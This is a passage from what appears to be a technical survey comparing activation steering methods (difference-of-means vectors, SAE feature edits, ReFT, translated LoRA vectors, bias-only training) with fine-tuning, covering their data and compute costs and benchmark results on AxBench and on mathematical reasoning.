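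The equivalences suggest that most of the table's ratings don't depend on whether a method uses a hook or changes the weights. If a hook adds a difference vector at every token, folding that vector into a bias instead leaves the model's output for every prompt unchanged, so reliability, generalisation and specificity can't change. Finding the vector also takes the same data and computation. Only the criteria that concern handling the change afterwards, above all reversibility, can differ. Abliteration has no column in the table, but it would share its behavioural ratings with the projection hook and its ratings for data and computation with difference vectors. Its reversibility rating would match that of full fine-tuning, since it overwrites the original weights.

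The table's ratings also follow the two axes at the start of this section more closely than they follow the line between weights and activations. LoRA gets the same "+" for reversibility as steering because it can be stored as a separate file. Trained activation edits get a "0" for both kinds of efficiency, lower than difference vectors, because they need gradient training and a dataset. SAE edits get a "−" for both because the ratings take into account the training of the SAE.

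Ostermann and colleagues also support their claims about steering with some evidence from weight edits. To show that steering effects can be combined, they cite work on task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts weights. For generalisation and data efficiency, they cite Arditi and colleagues, who used a hook for some experiments and a weight edit for others. If the two kinds of method were as distinct as the argument requires, these results could not simply be applied to steering. Xu and colleagues give more direct evidence that the methods behave alike. They scaled steering vectors, LoRA updates and local weight updates on two models and got similar curves. The tendency towards the target concept rose and then levelled off, while text quality was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions.

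Ostermann and colleagues define adaptation as any systematic method that reliably modifies a model's behaviour to meet new requirements, and they call the mechanism secondary to the outcome. This definition supports counting steering as adaptation, but it is a poor basis for calling steering a separate kind, because a hook and the same change written into the weights have the same outcome and differ only in mechanism.

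Ostermann and colleagues have a much stronger case for hooks that can't be folded into the weights. A model's existing matrices can't exactly reproduce a gate that adds a vector only for certain requests, an edit that stops when the answer begins, or a strength that an operator raises for one conversation and lowers for the next. Ostermann and colleagues recommend steering for changes that are contextual, conditional or temporary, and for those changes, acting on activations does affect what the model can be made to do.

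## How much data and computation does each method need?

The literature ratings in the last section gave difference vectors a "+" for data and compute efficiency and SAE edits a "−", but did not include numbers of examples. Recent experiments provide some of these numbers and show that calculating an edit often takes less data and computation than setting its strength or, for SAE edits, training the SAE.

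### Examples for one edit

A difference-of-means vector takes one forward pass for each example and then some averaging. The number of examples it needs depends on the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds vectors from 15 to 150 pairs of examples and compares each one's direction with that of a vector built from 500 pairs. The directions agree more closely as the number of pairs grows, but how quickly they do so varies notably between datasets. The smaller sets come from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates the agreement. The paper's main experiments use 250 examples per vector. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which uses pairs to choose individual coordinates of the activation to edit, reports that 300 to 500 pairs worked about as well as 1,000 on Gemma-2-9B.

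Steering also depends on which activations are recorded. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed on three models and changed only the text and token positions that the activations came from. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average when they used the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, and 19.8% of the time when they averaged over the tokens of answers that displayed it. They conclude that the useful signal is strongest just before the model produces the behaviour. Using more of these answers might not have made up the difference.

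Finding a steering vector requires only a yes-or-no label for each prompt, whereas supervised fine-tuning requires a written answer, which takes more work to produce. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) usually uses 200 labelled prompts to find a direction and 10 written answers to set its strength. It trains LoRA and ReFT on the same 10 answers. *AxBench* fine-tunes on 72 answers per concept.

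Reinforcement learning needs scores instead of written answers, and it needs them for fresh answers throughout training. Training on preferences can take a lot of computation even when it produces only a vector. *FineSteer* (2026) reports that BiPO, which trains one steering vector for all requests with a procedure similar to DPO, takes far more computation than its own method. The *FineSteer* method also needs data to train a gate that learns which requests to leave alone. Training the gate on 2,000 ordinary requests was enough to match the standard version.

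### Setting the strength

Every steering vector needs a strength, usually found by trying several. *AxBench* tests each concept on ten instructions, using five to choose the strength and five for the final score. With 14 candidate strengths, the choice requires 70 answers per concept, each up to 128 tokens long and rated by a second language model. For 500 concepts, one method at one layer requires 35,000 answers.

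Hsu and colleagues point out that a separate strength for each layer would cost much more. With ten candidate values and 32 layers, tuning one layer at a time takes 320 trials, and testing every combination takes $10^{32}$. In practice people use one strength for all layers. Hsu and colleagues instead compute the strength from the activation itself,

$$\alpha = c \cdot [h, 1]$$

where $c$ is a vector that they train separately for each layer and $[h, 1]$ is the activation with a 1 appended. Each training answer takes one forward and one backward pass, so this is much faster than generating and rating answers at many strengths. However, it uses gradient descent, so a method that starts from a simple difference of means is no longer training-free once its strength has been set this way.

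*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) avoids the search for SAE edits by setting each feature's strength to its average activation on correct answers. The computed strength still needs checking, because output can break down if the strength is too high. Gemma-2-2B refused 60.36% of the harmful requests in a standard test when edited at the computed strength, but at twice that strength its output broke down and it refused 7.50%.

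Fine-tuning also requires validation examples, to choose settings such as the step size and the number of passes through the data. Choosing any of these settings on the same questions used for the final score tends to make that score too high. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own benchmark, where they choose each method's strength on the full set of test prompts before measuring how well its effect carries over to other languages or smaller training sets.

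### The cost of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes far more data to train than any single vector. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained one for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. With 65,536 features and 4,096-dimensional activations, its encoder and decoder together contain about 537 million weights. Morise trained them on 77 million activation vectors, collected by running Llama on text. Choosing features then took another 10,000 to 16,000 texts for each of seven target behaviours, though the number also depends on the selection method.

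Building a public suite requires repeating this training at many layers. Cho and colleagues use a suite with about 32,000 features at each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. By the same arithmetic, its encoders and decoders contain about 8.6 billion weights, slightly more than the language model.

The training computation per edit depends on how many edits use the same suite of SAEs. Someone who downloads an existing suite needs no training computation. If a suite has to be trained, a single edit accounts for all of that computation, while each of a hundred edits accounts for one percent. An SAE can sometimes also be used on several versions of a model. Both *AxBench* and Cho and colleagues steer the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with SAEs trained on the base model. The "−" for compute efficiency is therefore fair for a new model but misleading for one that has public SAEs. Cho and colleagues list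 the dependence on such SAEs as a limitation of their method.

### The cost at run time

Adding a fixed vector to a 4,096-dimensional stream takes 4,096 additions per token. A model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so the extra arithmetic is negligible. Cho and colleagues put the overhead of their precomputed vectors at less than 0.1%. However, it is necessary to keep adding the vector as the model processes more tokens. When Morise added a vector at a single token, little of the shift in the activations carried over to the next one.

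Clamping an SAE feature takes a little more computation, because the hook must compute how active the feature already is. With an ordinary SAE, this uses one row of the encoder and adds 4,096 multiplications. In a top-k SAE, a feature counts as active only if it is among the $k$ strongest, so the hook must compute every feature. For an SAE of the size Morise trained, that takes about 268 million multiplications per token, or around 3% of the model's own computation.

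Computing a different vector for each request can also take little extra time. *FineSteer* reports 40.43 milliseconds per token for its request-specific vectors and 40.38 for a method with a fixed vector. These figures don't include the unsteered model, so they don't show how much time steering itself adds.

Abliteration adds no computation or memory use at run time, because the edited matrices have the same shapes as the originals. Neither does a LoRA merged into the weights or a steering vector added to an existing bias. If the model has no bias at that point, the new one requires an extra addition at every token. A prompt adds tokens that the model has to process or keep in memory for each conversation.

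### AxBench: the same concepts for every method

*AxBench* directly compares prompting, fine-tuning and activation edits, using 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary answers. Generating this text cost less than one US cent per concept.

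The models are the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with edits at two layers of each. The steered model answers general instructions, and a judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

and it is zero if any of the three scores is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one that is fluent and full of the concept but ignores the instruction gets nothing.

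| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank activation edit) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
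| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting ranks first on average because of its lead on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it is nearly tied with LoReFT. The full fine-tuning figures cover only 20 concepts on the smaller model, so its average isn't comparable with the others.

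LoReFT edits activations and scores higher than LoRA, which edits weights, so the type of edit doesn't by itself explain the scores. Gradient training doesn't guarantee a high score either, since the plain trained steering vector scored lowest. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but it is trained both to steer and to detect the concept, and it scored more than twice as high as the difference of means.

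*AxBench* also measures how well each method detects a concept in text, as the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, the difference of means reached 0.942, and the SAE features reached 0.695. Using the labelled examples to choose a better feature for each concept raised SAE detection to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A direction that reliably detects a concept may therefore be poor at producing it.

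The benchmark's concepts are easy to name in a sentence, which favors prompting. Its automatically generated labels often describe single words rather than broader ideas, which partly explains the poor SAE results, according to *AxBench*. Yang and colleagues have since tested 23 methods on the same two models, using new matched pairs of answers in which only one answer includes the concept. Activation methods with trained interventions tended to do better than those without, but any that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also caused more side effects.

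### Choosing better SAE features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature labels. They replace the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people gave to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each pair of feature and tag, they check whether the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens to predict the tag, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output. They keep the 50 best pairs.

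On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, a large improvement on the original SAE scores. Prompting still scored higher, even though the paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original concepts, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to simpler labels. LoRA might have improved too, but they took its figure from *AxBench* and did not train it on the tags. Easier concepts can't be the whole explanation, though. When scored only on whether the concept appeared in the answer, the SAE features did nearly as well as prompting, while randomly chosen features with their public labels did not.

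Another difference is that *AxBench* starts with a concept and looks for a way to steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with a large dictionary and look for features that match some tag well. Their result shows that an SAE contains good steering directions, but someone who needs one particular concept may not find it among the best 50 features.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tune the strength more thoroughly, testing 20 values on 20 instructions for each pair, which requires 20,000 answers for 50 pairs. They describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing a strength for each concept, so the two differ in how much tuning they did. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using its public SAEs.

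For most of the forums, the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on one server with H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors. Users had already supplied the tags, but a topic without a large tagged archive would need new labels. Once the SAE exists, the edit is still training-free under the definition used here, because choosing a feature and a strength requires no gradient descent. In practice, though, it loses much of the advantage of avoiding training, because it needs a trained SAE, labelled text and up to a day of computation, and anyone with labelled text can also train a rank-one edit directly.

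Cho and colleagues use a less demanding form of supervision. They have the model answer questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and choose the SAE features whose activity correlates best with right answers. A run with 4,000 questions, including evaluation, took 555 seconds on one consumer graphics card. On MMLU, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 52.21% to 55.48%. Fine-tuning reached 55.75% but changed more answers. The marks were essential, since accuracy fell to 6.24% when they were shuffled. It is less clear that the SAE was needed, since a difference-of-means method reached 55.13%.

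### How the ranking changes with more labels

Without labelled examples, a user can write a prompt or use an SAE feature that already has a label, and prompting worked far better in *AxBench*. The benchmark also includes a method that needs labelled examples only for its training concepts. It learns directions for 16,000 concepts, then trains a network to turn a written description into a direction. For new concepts at layer 20, these directions scored 0.415 on the smaller model and 0.466 on the larger one, higher than a difference of means computed from 144 examples. As with an SAE, the initial training takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once and each later edit takes little.

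Some activation methods can compete with fine-tuning when only a few labelled examples are available. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with LoRA and ReFT on 11 tasks and four models, and found that it did as well or better with only 10 written answers. However, their method also used labelled prompts, which the other two did not, and all three were limited to rank-one edits. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), activation edits outperformed LoRA on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B at every number of examples tested, although the paper doesn't present this as an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.

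*AxBench* reports the opposite result, with LoRA performing much better than the difference of means after training on 72 answers. The tasks may partly explain the conflict, since steering a model towards truthful answers can draw on behaviour it already shows, while *AxBench* requires the model to work an arbitrary concept into an unrelated answer. More labels don't always help the trained methods. In a smaller experiment with 6 to 144 examples, ReFT-r1 improved at first and then levelled off.

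Even with thousands of labels, how fine-tuning compares with SAE steering depends on the task. Using 4,000 questions, Cho and colleagues found that the two methods scored almost the same on MMLU, but on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, fine-tuning scored 35.32% and steering 30.93%. Steering results varied more between runs when the sample was small. With 108 examples of harmful requests, the refusal rate averaged 73.75%, with a standard deviation of 8.84 percentage points.

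Yang and colleagues find that methods differ sharply in how quickly they benefit from more data. They measure the share of its own full-data improvement that each method keeps with fewer examples, so their results don't show which method is best at a given data size. For example, if a difference of means kept 90% of its *AxBench* score with very few examples and LoRA kept only half, LoRA would still score higher, at about 0.31 compared with 0.22.

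## How much of fine-tuning's effect can an activation edit reproduce?

Some activation edits scored about as well as LoRA in the last section's comparisons, but equal scores don't show that two methods change a model in the same way. Adila and colleagues compare the changes directly by working out how a very small activation edit and a very small weight update each affect the output of an MLP block.

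### A small shift and a small weight change

In its simplest form, an MLP block with input $h$, input matrix $W_1$, nonlinear function $\phi$ and output matrix $W_d$ computes

$$m = \phi(W_1 h), \qquad y = W_d\,m$$

The entries of $m$ are the strengths of the block's neurons. Suppose an edit shifts the input by a small amount $\Delta h$. To first order, which means ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the change, the output changes by

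$$\Delta y_{\text{steer}} \approx W_d\left[\phi'(W_1h)\odot(W_1\,\Delta h)\right]$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$ and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes the two matrices instead, the output changes by

$$\Delta y_{\text{FT}} \approx (\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\left[\phi'(W_1h)\odot\big((\Delta W_1)\,h\big)\right]$$

The terms in brackets have the same form, and they are equal if $W_1\,\Delta h = (\Delta W_1)\,h$. The term $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ has no counterpart in the first expression. A shift before the MLP changes how active the neurons are, while fine-tuning can also change what each active neuron adds to the residual stream. The gated MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen multiply the outputs of two input matrices, which adds a second bracketed term to both expressions but still leaves $(\Delta W_d)\,m$ without a counterpart.

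Take a single neuron with $h = 2$, $W_1 = 3$ and $W_d = 0.5$, so that $m = W_1 h = 6$ and $y = W_d m = 3$. Raising $W_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, and so does raising $h$ by about 0.067. Raising $W_d$ by 0.1 adds $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$.

This term-by-term comparison doesn't rule out achieving the same effect with a shift before the MLP. In the example, shifting $h$ by 0.4 also adds 0.6. But the required shift grows in proportion to $h$, and in a block with thousands of neurons it would also depend on which ones were active, so a simple edit is unlikely to produce it. An edit to the MLP's output can add the missing term directly.

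### Why edit after the whole block?

Fine-tuning usually changes the attention weights too, and an edit to the MLP's output alone has to make up for that without access to the rest of the residual stream. Adila and colleagues therefore define an ideal edit, which they call the oracle:

$$\delta h_{\text{oracle}} = h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

Adding the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations after a block would give the base model exactly the fine-tuned model's activations there. One argument for placing the edit after the block is that it then acts on the whole residual stream. In a Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, but this doesn't show how much fine-tuning changed the MLP's output.

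A better reason to edit after the block is that the edit can then depend on the whole residual stream, including what the MLP didn't write. Multiplying the MLP's output by a matrix has little effect on a token where that output is close to zero.

A linear edit at the later position can't always copy a linear edit to the MLP's output, so the later position is not better in every respect. Adila and colleagues prove that the relative squared error of the best copy is a weighted average of $\sin^2\theta_i$, where the angles $\theta_i$ measure how differently the full stream and the edited MLP output arrange the same examples. If examples that are close together in one are also close together in the other, the angles are small and the copy is nearly exact. If every angle were 30 degrees, the error would be 25%.

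The edit they train is

$$h' = h + B\,\phi(Ah)$$

at every layer, where $A$ reduces the activation to eight numbers and $B$ expands them again. In the main experiments $\phi$ does nothing, so the edit has the shape of a LoRA applied to the stream instead of to a weight matrix. On six benchmarks of reading, common sense, mathematics and long inputs, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. ReFT, at the same size and also at every layer, fell short by 2.8 to 10.9 points. LoRA had about ten times as many trained parameters. It did worse than the new edit on the two models with one billion weights but better on Qwen 3 4B, where it scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the edit scored 0.9 below.

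Gradient descent on each task's examples sets the values of these edits, just as it sets a LoRA's, so the result shows how much an activation edit can express but not how well a difference-of-means vector would do. The edits also vary with the activation. When Adila and colleagues instead trained one constant vector per layer, the average gap to full fine-tuning was 1.7 to 4.7 points, so a constant vector accounted for most but not all of the gain on these tasks.

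Results were similar with less structured training. After instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B won 11.0% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with the linear edit, 11.3% with a nonlinear edit and 11.5% with full fine-tuning. The standard errors are about half a point, so these differences could be noise.

The experiments both change the position of the edit and apply it at every layer, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each choice contributes. The experiments also compare accuracy, so an edit could match the oracle's score while getting different questions right.

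### What neither can do alone

As Section 2 showed, neither changing a block's output weight nor applying a linear edit after the block can, on its own, change the block's computation from $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ to $2x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where $\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. Changing the weight affects only the ReLU term, and the linear edit scales both terms together.

Both changes together can reach the target. Halve the output weight to get $x + \tfrac12\text{ReLU}(x)$, then double the result. Adila and colleagues prove the general version for a block $x + W_2F(x)$. To get $Ax + BF(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ are now any two matrices and $A$ is invertible, the edit multiplies the stream by $A$ and the new output matrix is $A^{-1}B$. (Their appendix has $(A - I)^{-1}$ in place of $A^{-1}$, which appears to be a slip.)

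The proof holds the features $F$ fixed, but full fine-tuning can change them. Even a block with two ReLU neurons can produce $x$ itself, since $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. The edit can also avoid its limitation if $x$ and $F(x)$ lie along different directions in the stream, although separating them may take very large coefficients. The two methods therefore express different functions under the stated conditions, but a real model is less constrained than the example.

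Training a LoRA and an activation edit together gave little benefit at first, because early in training both learned to write along nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues then restricted the edit to directions orthogonal to the LoRA's. With this constraint, they report gains of up to 3.8 percentage points. That maximum matches the rise from 84.7% to 88.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, when they added the edit to a rank-8 LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B.

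However, a rank-16 LoRA without any edit scored 88.4%, with only slightly more trained parameters than the combination. Across nine pairs of model and task, the combination beat the rank-16 LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, tied once, and lost three times, by up to 5.0 points. Most of the 3.8 points may therefore come from training more parameters, and the experiments give only weak evidence that real tasks need functions like $2x + \text{ReLU}(x)$.

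### Turning a LoRA into a steering vector

Instead of training an activation edit to do what fine-tuning does, one can fine-tune first and translate the result. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a trained LoRA and multiply its weight update by a number $s$, so that $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. They then measure how fast a layer's activation changes as $s$ moves away from zero:

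$$v(x) = \frac{\partial h(x, s)}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=0}, \qquad h(x, s) \approx h(x) + s\,v(x)$$

The vector $v(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$, but a steering vector has to be the same for every prompt, so it is set to the mean of $v(x)$ over many prompts. As with Mazzawi and colleagues' edits in Section 2, the mean is the constant with the smallest squared error. Each LoRA gives its own vector, and adding the vectors combines the LoRAs' behaviours.

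The translation introduces two errors, and Kunda and colleagues prove a bound on each. The straight-line approximation is off by at most

$$\tfrac12\,K s^2$$

where $K$ measures how sharply the activation curves as $s$ increases. Doubling the strength makes this bound at least four times as large, so the translation is least reliable for strong updates. The averaging error, as a mean squared distance between $v(x)$ and its average, is at most

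$$\tfrac12\,L^2Q^2$$

Here $L$ is the largest distance between the activations of any two prompts in the sample, and $Q$ measures how quickly the LoRA's effect changes from one activation to another. In an extreme case, a LoRA pushes the activations of half the prompts one way along a direction and those of the other half equally far the opposite way, so the average shift is zero and the steering vector does nothing.

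Both bounds are upper limits on the error in one layer's activations. A small bound guarantees a good translation at that layer, but the translation may still be good when the bound is large. Neither bound measures how much the error grows in later layers.

Kunda and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points, or in archaic and pompous language, using about 10,000 examples for each style. They tested every combination of the three styles. With steering at a single layer, the translated vectors produced the requested styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.4% for a difference of means and 30.3% for the best of the other steering methods. Translating the effect of fine-tuning into a vector therefore worked better than comparing activations directly, but it requires fine-tuning the model first.

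Comparing the translated vectors with the LoRAs themselves shows more clearly how much the translation loses. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of answers in the requested style, first with the LoRAs merged into the weights and then with the translated vectors added at every layer.

| Model | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.8 → 69.8 | 98.5 → 89.2 | 87.0 → 70.2 | 89.4 → 76.4 |
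| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 77.5 → 0.3 | 91.2 → 64.1 | 61.3 → 33.4 | 76.7 → 32.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 62.3 → 0.3 | 93.2 → 55.9 | 50.0 → 45.0 | 68.5 → 33.7 |

On Qwen, the edit reproduces most of the effect. On the other two models, the analogies disappear almost completely, while much of the bullet-point formatting remains. The averaging error could explain why the analogies are harder to reproduce, since a bullet point is the same on any subject but a good analogy has to suit the question. But Qwen kept most of its analogies, so the type of behaviour can't be the whole reason.

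Kunda and colleagues also adjusted the combined LoRAs to reduce the curvature and the variation between prompts. This raised the average single-layer score from 42.6% to 46.4%, as expected from the bounds. But nearly all the gain came from Qwen, and the adjustment included other training, so it isn't a clean test of the bounds.

### Reasoning from one trained vector per layer

A reasoning model writes out long step-by-step working before it gives an answer. Developers often produce one by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a very small intervention might do the same.

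Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, tested this by adding one trainable vector to the residual stream after every layer and freezing the original weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds $32 \times 4{,}096 = 131{,}072$ parameters, as many as a rank-16 LoRA adds to a single $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix. They trained the vectors with reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if it gave the correct final answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained a rank-4 LoRA and the full model the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems, with training on the matching set.

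| Test | Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
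| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors get close to full training in most rows, but the untrained scores make the result look stronger than it is. A model that solves 0.6% of school math problems can't do arithmetic, can't follow the answer format, or can't stop in time. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.9% on GSM8K for the same untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a different prompt and another model to grade the answers. The vectors recover 94% of the gain from full training if the baseline is 0.6%, and about 81% if it is 51.9%, though the second figure is only a rough comparison. Much of what the model learned under every method in these runs was probably how to present an answer.

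In one row of the table, the vectors beat full training by seven points. Sinii and colleagues attribute such cases to the benefit of changing fewer parameters, but they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full training might have scored higher with different ones.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), used harder problems and, for Qwen, a larger model. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.9% with vectors and 43.8% with full training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.8% and 26.4%. The vectors again accounted for nearly all of the gain. Some of that gain is available without training, by choosing tokens less randomly. Before this training, Qwen scores 14.3% when it samples tokens according to their probabilities and 24.8% when it always picks the most probable token. For Llama, the figures are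 11.7% and 21.5%.

Sinii and colleagues then trained a vector at one layer at a time. The vector for Qwen's last layer raised the score from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half of the gain from full training. It mainly made the answer more likely to begin with the word "To". When they instead appended "To" to every prompt, without the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The opening of a solution evidently affects the rest of it, which the model could already write without the vector.

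Vectors at earlier layers reproduced more of the effect, up to about 40% for Qwen, and no single word explains what they do. The same vector is added at every token, but later blocks process it differently depending on the token, so a constant edit can end up changing each token differently. In Qwen, the resulting shifts still pointed in much the same direction one layer later, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and then diverged. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

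### Steering a base model at chosen moments

Venhoff and colleagues separate what a reasoning model does from when it does it. They first train an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on activations averaged over each sentence of the reasoning model's chain of thought. The SAE sorts these sentences into broad categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then train a steering vector in the base model, along with a small network that sets the vector's strength. They use gradient descent to adjust both so that the base model predicts the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagree.

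The resulting hybrid runs both models. If they predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs it. If they disagree, the SAE assigns the reasoning model's activation to a category, and the base model generates the next token with that category's vector added. The hybrid is scored by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that it closes.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models come from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. The R1-Distill models come from distillation, here supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. QwQ-32B had supervised training on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning.

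| Reasoning model | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, other MATH problems | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
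| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

The average for the ORZ models is 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for supervised distillation, but this matches their results for individual models only if QwQ-32B is included, as the four R1-Distill models alone average about 8%. Size and starting point alone don't explain the difference between the ORZ and distilled models, since ORZ-32B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B all build on Qwen2.5-32B.

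The hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which has to run throughout and is used to identify where the base model is about to diverge from it. Controls on ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B test whether that help is enough by itself. The complete method closed about 77% of the gap on both models, while choosing categories at random closed 20% to 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model, so knowing when to intervene doesn't help unless the vectors have a relevant effect. Steering at random positions closed 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse.

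The results on hard problems are also weaker than the 76% figure. The two smallest ORZ models have little to recover, since ORZ-0.5B gets only 36.6% on MATH500 even after training. For the 7B and 32B models, the hybrid closed between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two sets of MATH problems. The rest of the gap might come from something that reinforcement learning added to the model, or it might be more than a handful of vectors at one layer can express. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the same two explanations are possible for the poor distillation results.

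### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

Experiments on backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another, show what distillation may add. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write solutions to 300 problems and marked where it backtracked. They fed the same text to this model and to its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. They then computed a difference-of-means vector for each model.

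The base model's vector and the reasoning model's vector were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the reasoning model, the model backtracked more, as measured by how often words such as "wait" appeared. The reasoning model's own vector had about the same effect. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model at any strength they tried.

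The vector has no large component along the unembedding direction for "wait", so it doesn't work by directly raising that word's probability. Vectors from other kinds of reasoning sentences had much less effect, although random noise also increased the number of "wait"s somewhat. The vector's direction is also active in much of the text that isn't followed by backtracking, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals the model combines. They studied only one reasoning model.

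A plausible explanation is that the base model already represents something about the text that tends to come before backtracking, perhaps that the current approach is in doubt, but that nothing later in the model turns this into a change of approach until fine-tuning builds the connection. The hybrid experiments include the same pair of models, labeled R1-Distill-8B, and steering the base model recovered essentially nothing there.

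### Does training only teach a model when to reason?

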